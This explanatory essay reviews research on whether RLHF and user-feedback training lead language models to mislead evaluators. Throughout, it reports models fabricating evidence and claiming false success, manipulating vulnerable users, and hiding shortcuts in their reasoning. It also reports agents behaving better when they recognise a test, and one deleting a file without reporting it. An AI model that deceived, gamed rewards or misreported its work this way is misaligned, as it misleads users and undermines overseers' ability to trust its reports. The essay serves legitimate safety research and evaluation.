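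The CUDA example shows why. When an agent that hides its errors has a 50% chance of success, its log is silent only after a failure. An evaluator who knew the policy would read every silent log as a hidden failure, and the agent's observed value would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. The same evaluator would read a silent log as harmless if it came from an agent that always stops after the driver. When an evaluator's beliefs match the true frequencies, their overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without looking at anything, by calculating how well the policy does.

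Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and anyone able to do the calculation would hardly need RLHF. But it helps show that evaluators with a limited view go wrong when they judge a new policy using beliefs that don't fit it. Experience could improve those beliefs, but only if evaluators sometimes find out what happened when a log showed nothing. Even then, no single, fixed level of trust would make quiet installation win in the NumPy example.

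Some of the other assumptions favor RLHF. With limited data, the reward model would add ordinary estimation errors to those that come from the evaluator's beliefs. People also don't choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and Lang and colleagues expect real choices to cause problems at least as bad. A different rule for choosing wouldn't always help. In one of their examples, the best action usually looks the same as an inferior one but occasionally leads to a third, visibly different outcome. Training selects the inferior action if evaluators prefer the shared appearance, because that action always has it, and selects the third outcome if they prefer that instead.

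The standard algorithm learns exactly the observed return only if observations are deterministic. When the same state can produce different observations, the evaluator's choices average over that noise in a way the algorithm doesn't account for.

### Misunderstanding, later harm and unseen actions

Lang and Forré extend the model to evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it. They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so they describe a person's beliefs by which features the person thinks are present and how strong the person thinks those features are.

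In one of their examples, four features of code matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator reads several pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the ratings contain no information about how bad one would be. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities could therefore fit the ratings perfectly.

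Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity. The difference between its rating and the rating of the code that the evaluator wrongly thought was merely valid is the value the evaluator puts on a vulnerability. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations that evaluators believe they have seen can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can actually occur. This still works only if the algorithm has information about which vulnerability the evaluator missed.

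Lang and Forré therefore show that the belief model need not be exact. A richer model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, hypothesizing that human concepts can be recovered as linear combinations of these features. The paper is theoretical and does not test this experimentally.

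The original model also covers only what happens during the interaction. *RLHS* (2025) addresses harm that comes later, when a user acts on an AI system's advice. An evaluator who sees the entire conversation may still mispredict the result of following that advice.

The model also omits direct reports from the agent to the evaluator, which matter for language models. Observations in it depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can't tell the evaluator how things went. Lang and colleagues mention an AI asset manager that assures its client of gains while the portfolio shrinks, but they leave this case out of their analysis.

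Li and colleagues object that hand-specified models of an evaluator's beliefs don't carry over to open-ended work in free-form language. They study agents that search for answers, shop online or play professional roles, where an evaluator may check the outcome but not the steps. In their search task, the agents had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. They almost never used it before training, but almost always did after training on task success alone. The reward came from correct answers, not human ratings, so the experiment doesn't test the model of the evaluator's beliefs. It does show how quickly training can favour a prohibited step that the reward doesn't account for.

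## Do language models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Lang and colleagues' theorems do not show whether RLHF makes language models better at fooling real people. Wen and colleagues tested this with about 150 hours of human judging and presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. People approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. They also approved a larger share of the incorrect outputs.

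Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry", meaning misleading outputs that arise from ordinary RLHF without anyone designing for them. Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose. One group told a model to deceive its readers, another trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code, and a third used a reward with known loopholes. A sceptic could say those models misbehaved only because researchers had made them do so. Wen and colleagues claim that their effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and the later dispute is mostly about whether their practices were standard.

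### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. The average passage has about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than most people can read in three minutes. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong answer. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

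The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Llama-2-7B first learned to imitate people's answers and arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned to imitate reference solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with reinforcement learning, in three separate setups:

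- Reading, task-specific reward: the reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments, which came from an earlier study of debate between AI systems.
- Reading, general reward: the reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons that users of ChatbotArena had made between ordinary chatbot answers.
- Programming: a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of its problem's tests.

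Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The test results had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness. This makes the two tests a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer, but strictly speaking the programming run simulated RLHF, because its reward didn't come from human ratings.

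For the reading task, 35 human evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question and could see the whole passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. These were the evaluators who remained after Wen and colleagues dropped careless ones, including readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

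### More approval, more mistakes

The human error rate is the share of all outputs that people misjudged, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
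|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, people accepted 59% more of the wrong answers and 62% more of the wrong programs.

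The other two columns, approval and error rate, help rule out the possibility that false positives rose simply because people became more willing to approve everything, right or wrong. Accepting a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting a right one raises the error rate but lowers approval. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found, half the sum of the two increases gives the extra wrong outputs accepted, and half the difference (error rate minus approval) gives the extra right outputs rejected. By this calculation, people accepted 14.35 more wrong programs per 100 outputs and rejected almost the same number of right ones as before, so practically all the additional approval went to faulty programs. For reading with the general reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and rejected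 one fewer right answer. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected about 5 more right ones.

Even before RLHF, the reading evaluators had an error rate above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. Part of the reason may be that "not sure" counted as a rejection, even when the answer was right. Still, these evaluators had little ability to check what they were reading, so the experiment is weaker evidence about evaluators who can check.

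The error rate rose for most evaluators: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% (nine of ten students) in programming. The programming result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both reading setups). People did not try less hard when checking work from after the training. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

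### How the outputs misled people

The original reading model and the trained one both produced made-up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The original model gave a vague argument that publishers would save money. The trained model produced a long quotation full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

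The trained model also picked real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. In a story about beings called Belphins, both versions of the model wrongly chose "an alien race" over "robots". The evaluator dismissed the original model's quotations as irrelevant but thought the trained model had provided the necessary evidence. This kind of error is harder to catch, because someone who looks up the quotation will find it in the text. The trained model was also more consistent. The original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error.

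After training, the model's faulty programs more often passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they contained fewer of the errors that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

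In one example, the original model put the main check in a separate function, where the evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead. The evaluators couldn't follow its program, so they wrote tests and approved it when those passed. But it passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

All three changes help a program get past a reviewer, but the reward directly favours only passing simple tests, not unreadable code. The tangled structure may be a by-product of whatever made the programs pass, and the examples don't show that the model learned anything about its readers.

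### Training on correct answers

To find out whether the flawed rewards caused the effect, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true objective. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and many evaluators chose "not sure". In programming, people's confidence became a better guide to whether the program was right. This control supports the claim that the exploit comes from the gap between the training reward and the truth. It also shows that the training software could improve the models, which matters for the dispute below.

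### A probe that had caught planted flaws

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers at Anthropic had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The Anthropic researchers took the difference between the activations for a true and a false answer to a simple question, such as whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and measured how far the activations for a program pointed in the same direction as that difference.

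The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible, searched over many settings and reported the best result, but the probe still did little better than guessing on their own model.

They conclude that detectors that work on planted deception may not work on deception that arises unintentionally. That is a sound warning about how to test detectors, but the result may have a simpler explanation than well-hidden deception. The sleeper agent behaves differently when it gets its trigger, and this switch leaves a trace in its activations. A model that writes a faulty program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign that the program is faulty, so a probe would have nothing to find.

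Later work on lie detectors hasn't settled which explanation is right. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers models with up to 405 billion parameters and reports that larger models yield stronger detectors. Its test data pair a truthful answer with a deceptive answer to the same query, so they don't cover honest mistakes that happen to be persuasive.

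### A missing story and a shortened one

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the reading experiment to AI feedback and ended up questioning the experiment itself. Their article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment is good evidence that models learn to mislead in standard RLHF.

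In their first run with the original code and the general reward, the reward went up and accuracy went slightly down, as expected. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model, from before RLHF, answered B in 88.5% of cases. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this. If A and B are the right answer equally often, a model that always gives the same letter is right half the time, and accuracy in the original experiment was about 50%.

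Chandna and colleagues found two likely causes in the code. First, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was necessary, but far less than this. Second, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check the argument against the text.

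To estimate the damage, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened version contained enough information to determine the right answer. According to the version of their article on LessWrong, a discussion forum, GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set insufficient, and 86.4% in the validation set. Its judgment is credible, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full text. However, they asked whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously". A story's opening can make one option more likely without settling the answer, so the stories judged insufficient may still have contained useful clues.

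In the control run, training on true correctness improved the reading model's accuracy. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have found some way of doing better than choosing the same letter every time. It might have used the questions whose answers come early in the story, or patterns in how right and wrong options are worded. This suggests that persuasion was not the only thing the policy could learn, though the reward model gave it almost no incentive to learn anything else.

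If the trained model behaved like the models in the re-examination, it always argued for option B, had read only the beginning of the text, and was rewarded for sounding convincing. Such training would unsurprisingly make its arguments more persuasive. The model probably hadn't learned to read the text and then cover up its mistakes. The finding that people became more willing to accept the wrong answers still holds, because the human study doesn't depend on how the arguments were produced.

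### What happened when the model could read the story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts to require the policy to reason before choosing an answer and to tell the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

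Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. The new model's answers were also fairly evenly divided between A and B. The training curves start even lower, at 36%, which is worse than guessing. Some early answers ran out of space before reaching a choice, so part of the gain probably came from learning to finish in the required format. Final accuracy was still more than twenty points better than guessing.

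Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of the corrected run's limits. They repeated only one of the three setups. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had a small academic budget. They also did not repeat the human study, so they have no false positive rate for the corrected model.

The missing false positive rate matters because a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers were as persuasive as those in the original experiment with the general reward. People would accept about 70% of them, and since 28% of the model's answers were wrong, that would be about 20 in every 100 answers. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so if people accepted 47% of those, that would have been 24 in every 100. Users would then be misled slightly less often overall after training,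 but they would be considerably more likely to accept each wrong answer. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

An additional run produced the most awkward result for both sides. Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but went back to giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had predicted. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

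This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing and shortened stories. The stories were missing and shortened in this run too, yet by their definition no reward hacking occurred, so the older model or the older prompts must have contributed. They acknowledge that they didn't separate those two changes, but argue that the original finding is fragile whichever one was responsible.

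Their definition is also stricter than the claim they are testing. Wen and colleagues claimed that models become more convincing without becoming more correct, which does not require accuracy to fall. In the original experiment, it fell by only about two points. A model that stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would also fit the claim. This additional run may have produced such a model, but only human evaluators could have shown whether it did. The run is therefore evidence that the small drop in accuracy is not robust, but it provides little evidence about the rise in human error.

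### The reply by Wen and colleagues

The two groups discussed the criticisms but didn't reach agreement. Wen and colleagues make three main points in a reply that appears in the LessWrong version but not the ICLR version.

They defend the shortened texts by saying that cutting off long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used. They concede that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid it, but argue that many other companies may not. This is the weakest part of their reply, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would be unlikely to choose a setting that removes nine-tenths of the story.

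They reply that giving the reward model little information is realistic, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. Someone who rates a chatbot's summary of a long report, for example, has often not read the report. But in the earlier debate study that supplied the task-specific verdicts, human judges could read opposing arguments, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. The reward model had neither, so the policy wasn't penalized for inventing quotations. The reward model also had less information than the study's own evaluators, who could see the passage.

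Finally, Wen and colleagues argue that intention is a matter of degree. They did not tell the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception as such, and a reward that can be exploited doesn't by itself make the result intentional. That seems right, and bugs are unintended almost by definition. The critique undermines the word "standard" rather than "unintended". In the reply, they describe their work as a model organism, a system that researchers build to have a flaw so that they can study it, but the original paper had set the experiment apart from studies that build the flaw in.

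Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these features of the setup. That isn't quite accurate for the missing story, since an appendix lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the story. However, the same list also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the code did supply the beginning of it. Readers could not tell which omissions were real. The paper does not mention the cut at 482 tokens.

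### The programming result

The programming experiment has different, milder problems. Its code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected 30% to 35% of them, and also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have pushed the model towards dense programs, which are harder to read, and that the missing parts of descriptions may have led it to write extra code for cases that might come up.

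The researchers did not retrain the programming model, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. There are good reasons to agree. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions reached the model in full, and the reward did check the program's behaviour, although very incompletely. The control model, which was trained on all the tests, presumably worked under the same length limits, yet it became more accurate and misled people much less. If so, the limits alone can't explain the result, and the two-test reward must be a large part of the cause.

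Another weakness is that the reward closely resembles the evaluators' method. The model trained on passing two simple tests, and the evaluators then judged it mainly by writing a few simple tests, so we would expect it to get better at passing them. Wen and colleagues could answer that RLHF is supposed to work this way, since a reward model is meant to resemble the evaluators. The evaluators' tests were also new to the model, so what it learned did carry over to real people. But the experiment only shows what happens when the reward has the same blind spots as the human judges. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on real verdicts about programs would acquire those blind spots.

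The programming result comes from ten evaluators and one small model, with a p-value just below 5%, so it is only suggestive. It is still the better of the two pieces of evidence, because the known bugs don't easily explain it.

### Refuted, or true under certain conditions?

The re-examination refutes the claim that the reading experiment shows what standard RLHF does, but not the effect itself. It shows that the effect is likely when the model can't work out the right answer and its judge can't recognise it. The model then can't earn more reward by being right more often, and being right wouldn't earn it more reward from that judge anyway. This leaves training little to improve except the quality of the argument.

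That condition is unusual for a question about a short story, but it could be common in the tasks where people most want AI's help, such as forecasts or unanswered research questions. In those cases the truth is unavailable because the task is hard, so fixing a setting in the code won't help.

Chandna and colleagues restored the story to the policy and the reward model together, so their re-examination can't show whether both halves of the condition are necessary. The most informative run would give the full story to the policy alone, so that the policy could find the right answer but the reward model couldn't recognise it. Training might then make the policy more accurate, because true answers are usually easier to argue for, or it might make the policy more skilled at arguing for whichever option sounds better. Neither group reports such a run, and nobody appears to have repeated the human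 study with the bugs fixed.

Two later experiments address parts of the gap, both using AI models instead of human judges. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a simulated listener's beliefs. Against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps on one set of test cases. This isn't unintended sophistry, because persuasion was the stated goal. But a reward model that can't see the story comes close to rewarding persuasion alone, so the result makes it more plausible that such a reward would encourage invented evidence.

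In the other experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge received the whole problem and the whole visible solution, and the trained model could solve most of the problems. Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then declined as training continued, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The condition drawn from the reading experiment may therefore be too narrow, since the model learned to fool a judge that had complete information but too little skill. Here, though, training made the model better at mathematics before it made it better at fooling the judge. The experiment had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have accepted the same wrong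 solutions.

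## Evidence from users' feedback and from automated judges

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators, told them how to judge, and dropped the careless ones. Developers also collect feedback from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, but nobody trains these users or checks their clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is still attractive because it costs nothing and measures something companies care about.

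Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so agreement and flattery can win approval from them that they might not win from a paid rater. Users' messages also reveal a good deal about them, so training can reward a trick that works on only one kind of person. The model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on raters' judgments can only reward tricks that work on raters on average. Users do have an advantage over raters, since they know what they wanted and may find out later whether the answer was any good, but they have usually given their feedback by then.

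### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when these clicks become the training reward. They simulated the users with language models, because repeatedly exposing real people to a model that might learn to manipulate them would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, and a second language model supplied each user's feedback. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a verdict on each reply and not a comparison between two, then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The next round used the updated model. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings.

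| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
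| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved acceptably except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting closely resembles the software-installation example in Lang and colleagues' theory. The user sees the chat but not the failed call to the booking system, and tends to give an honest report of the failure a thumbs-down. This is clearly a case of looking right instead of being right. The therapy setting is less clear, because the user sees the whole answer and likes it. The user is overrating the answer only if the true objective is their welfare and not their satisfaction at that moment. Williams and colleagues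 call the wider class "feedback gaming" and include Wen and colleagues' unintended sophistry in it.

In these first runs, every simulated user could be manipulated into approving. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the runs for those conversations with a mix of users. Most users rewarded sound advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

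Good feedback from 98% of users didn't prevent this because the model could tell the two groups apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would please two users in a hundred and put off most of the rest. When it can encourage only the 2%, it gains their approval and loses none from the others, who rate only their own conversations. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. The result held when the researchers removed that hint, though the model still needs some difference between the groups to distinguish them.

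Targeted behaviour is also hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change, even in models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the differences from the original model disappeared.

The obvious remedies did not work well either. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, discard conversations in which the assistant behaved badly. That helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

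All the clicks came from language models prompted to react in particular ways. The experiment therefore assumed that some users reward harmful answers, and tested whether a model would learn to exploit this in training. It doesn't estimate how many real users reward harmful answers, or how consistently. Williams and colleagues describe the advice setting as unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the risky step then had a good experience and credited the chatbot. They cite Wen and colleagues' human study as evidence about real people, arguing that paid raters should be harder to game than users. The argument is reasonable, but the study is now partly in doubt.

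### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their clicks probably made the shift larger. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and calls the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Since the company changed several things at once,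 including the use of memory and fresher data, outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal as the new reward, so it was badly suited to finding a fault in that signal.

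After the release, OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. Users' reactions therefore helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it, probably because people enjoy a single flattering answer but soon notice when a model praises everything. The case is good evidence that a reward based on clicks can help a bad model get through testing, but much weaker evidence that people were fooled for long.

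### When persuasion costs accuracy

Neither case measures whether people end up believing false things. The best evidence on that comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Those in the main treatment groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants reported their views before and after. The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

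In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of two open models, this raised the average shift from about 6 percentage points to about 9. The gain was much smaller, 0.6 points on average, for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively.

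The most effective instruction, to give people information, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the others. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Few people can check 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, which may be part of why a dense argument works even when some of it is wrong.

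This evidence comes from far more people than the 45 evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, but it concerns a different question. The models were told to persuade, so the result wasn't unintended. The reward model predicted changes of opinion, not approval, and it selected among finished replies without changing the model that wrote them. The results are still relevant here because they show that choosing replies for their effect on people can lower accuracy when people can't easily check them. A month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion remained.

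### How well do people know their own preferences?

RLHF treats a click as a record of what someone prefers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their choice was secretly switched. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, much as paid raters do. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

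One participant chose an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. This effect is called choice blindness. Psychologists had studied it earlier by swapping photographs of faces that people had just picked as the more attractive.

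Wu concludes that people construct preferences as they are asked for them, so the ratings that enter RLHF depend on how developers ask. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower point that people can write a fluent justification for an answer they had just rejected, so asking raters to justify their choices in writing may not improve the ratings. The swap happened after participants chose, and ordinary training involves no such swap, so it would still have recorded their original choice. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original answer, or described the trick afterwards, so a participant who didn't object may still have noticed the swap.

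Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of a standard dataset. Random swaps shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. For preferences that are close to even, mislabeling a share e of the pairs shrinks the gap to 1 − 2e of its original size, so 25% of the labels would have to be wrong to halve it. In the experiment, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The usual quality check, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were wrong.

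When half the labels were wrong, the data no longer contained any preference. The reward model's scores still correlated with answer length, more strongly than before (0.39, up from 0.16). Picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers then gave no real improvement over picking at random, although the reward model's scores rose with every increase in the number of candidates. A policy trained against such a model could learn to write long answers even if no rater had ever preferred them.

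### Judges that are not people

Replacing human evaluators with software would remove boredom and vanity, but models could still learn to look right instead of being right. Every click in Williams and colleagues' experiment came from a language model, and the maths model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to write wrong solutions that an AI judge accepted. Wu tested fifteen models as judges and found them unreliable under pressure. When the experimenter calmly told them they had made the opposite choice, nine almost always objected. When the experimenter stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more reliable.

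Training can also affect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google estimated this effect in its 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

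The 61% refers to the vocabulary in the reasoning, not to the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, because the features are an indirect measure, but it suggests that training changed the model's wording more than its openness and didn't reduce the shortcuts at all.

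In a comparable run where the judge could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run. That inference is reasonable, though it rests on one pair of runs. Lang and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect this pattern. When a score depends on what a judge can see, a model can improve it by taking fewer shortcuts or by showing fewer of them. If the judge was software, the case falls outside the definition of an appearance-over-substance exploit, but only because that definition requires a human evaluator.

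### How current models report their own work

Reports from the second half of 2026 give mixed results on whether models present their work honestly, and they often measure cheating and honesty about cheating together. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

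By December there were signs of improvement. The security firm Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could game the task instead of doing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports gaming rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. These figures measure only how often agents game a task, and a model that rarely does so may still exaggerate what it has achieved.

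*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a set of tests that peralice calls very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, but overall it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much. At first peralice thought the runs flagged by the automatic grader were false alarms, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. Peralice then checked the code more closely and found that the model had reported using numbers slightly different from the ones in its program, and that the difference changed what the solution did.

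peralice also found that the cheating rate depended on whether the model had been told about the test. In one scenario, a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Low rates in published tests may therefore owe something to models recognising that they are in one.

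A model can overstate its work without lying. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, describes an exercise with teams of scientists in which the model overestimated how new its ideas were. The system card attributes this to poor calibration, in a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that wrongly judges its idea to be original will call it original whether or not it has been rewarded for sounding impressive.

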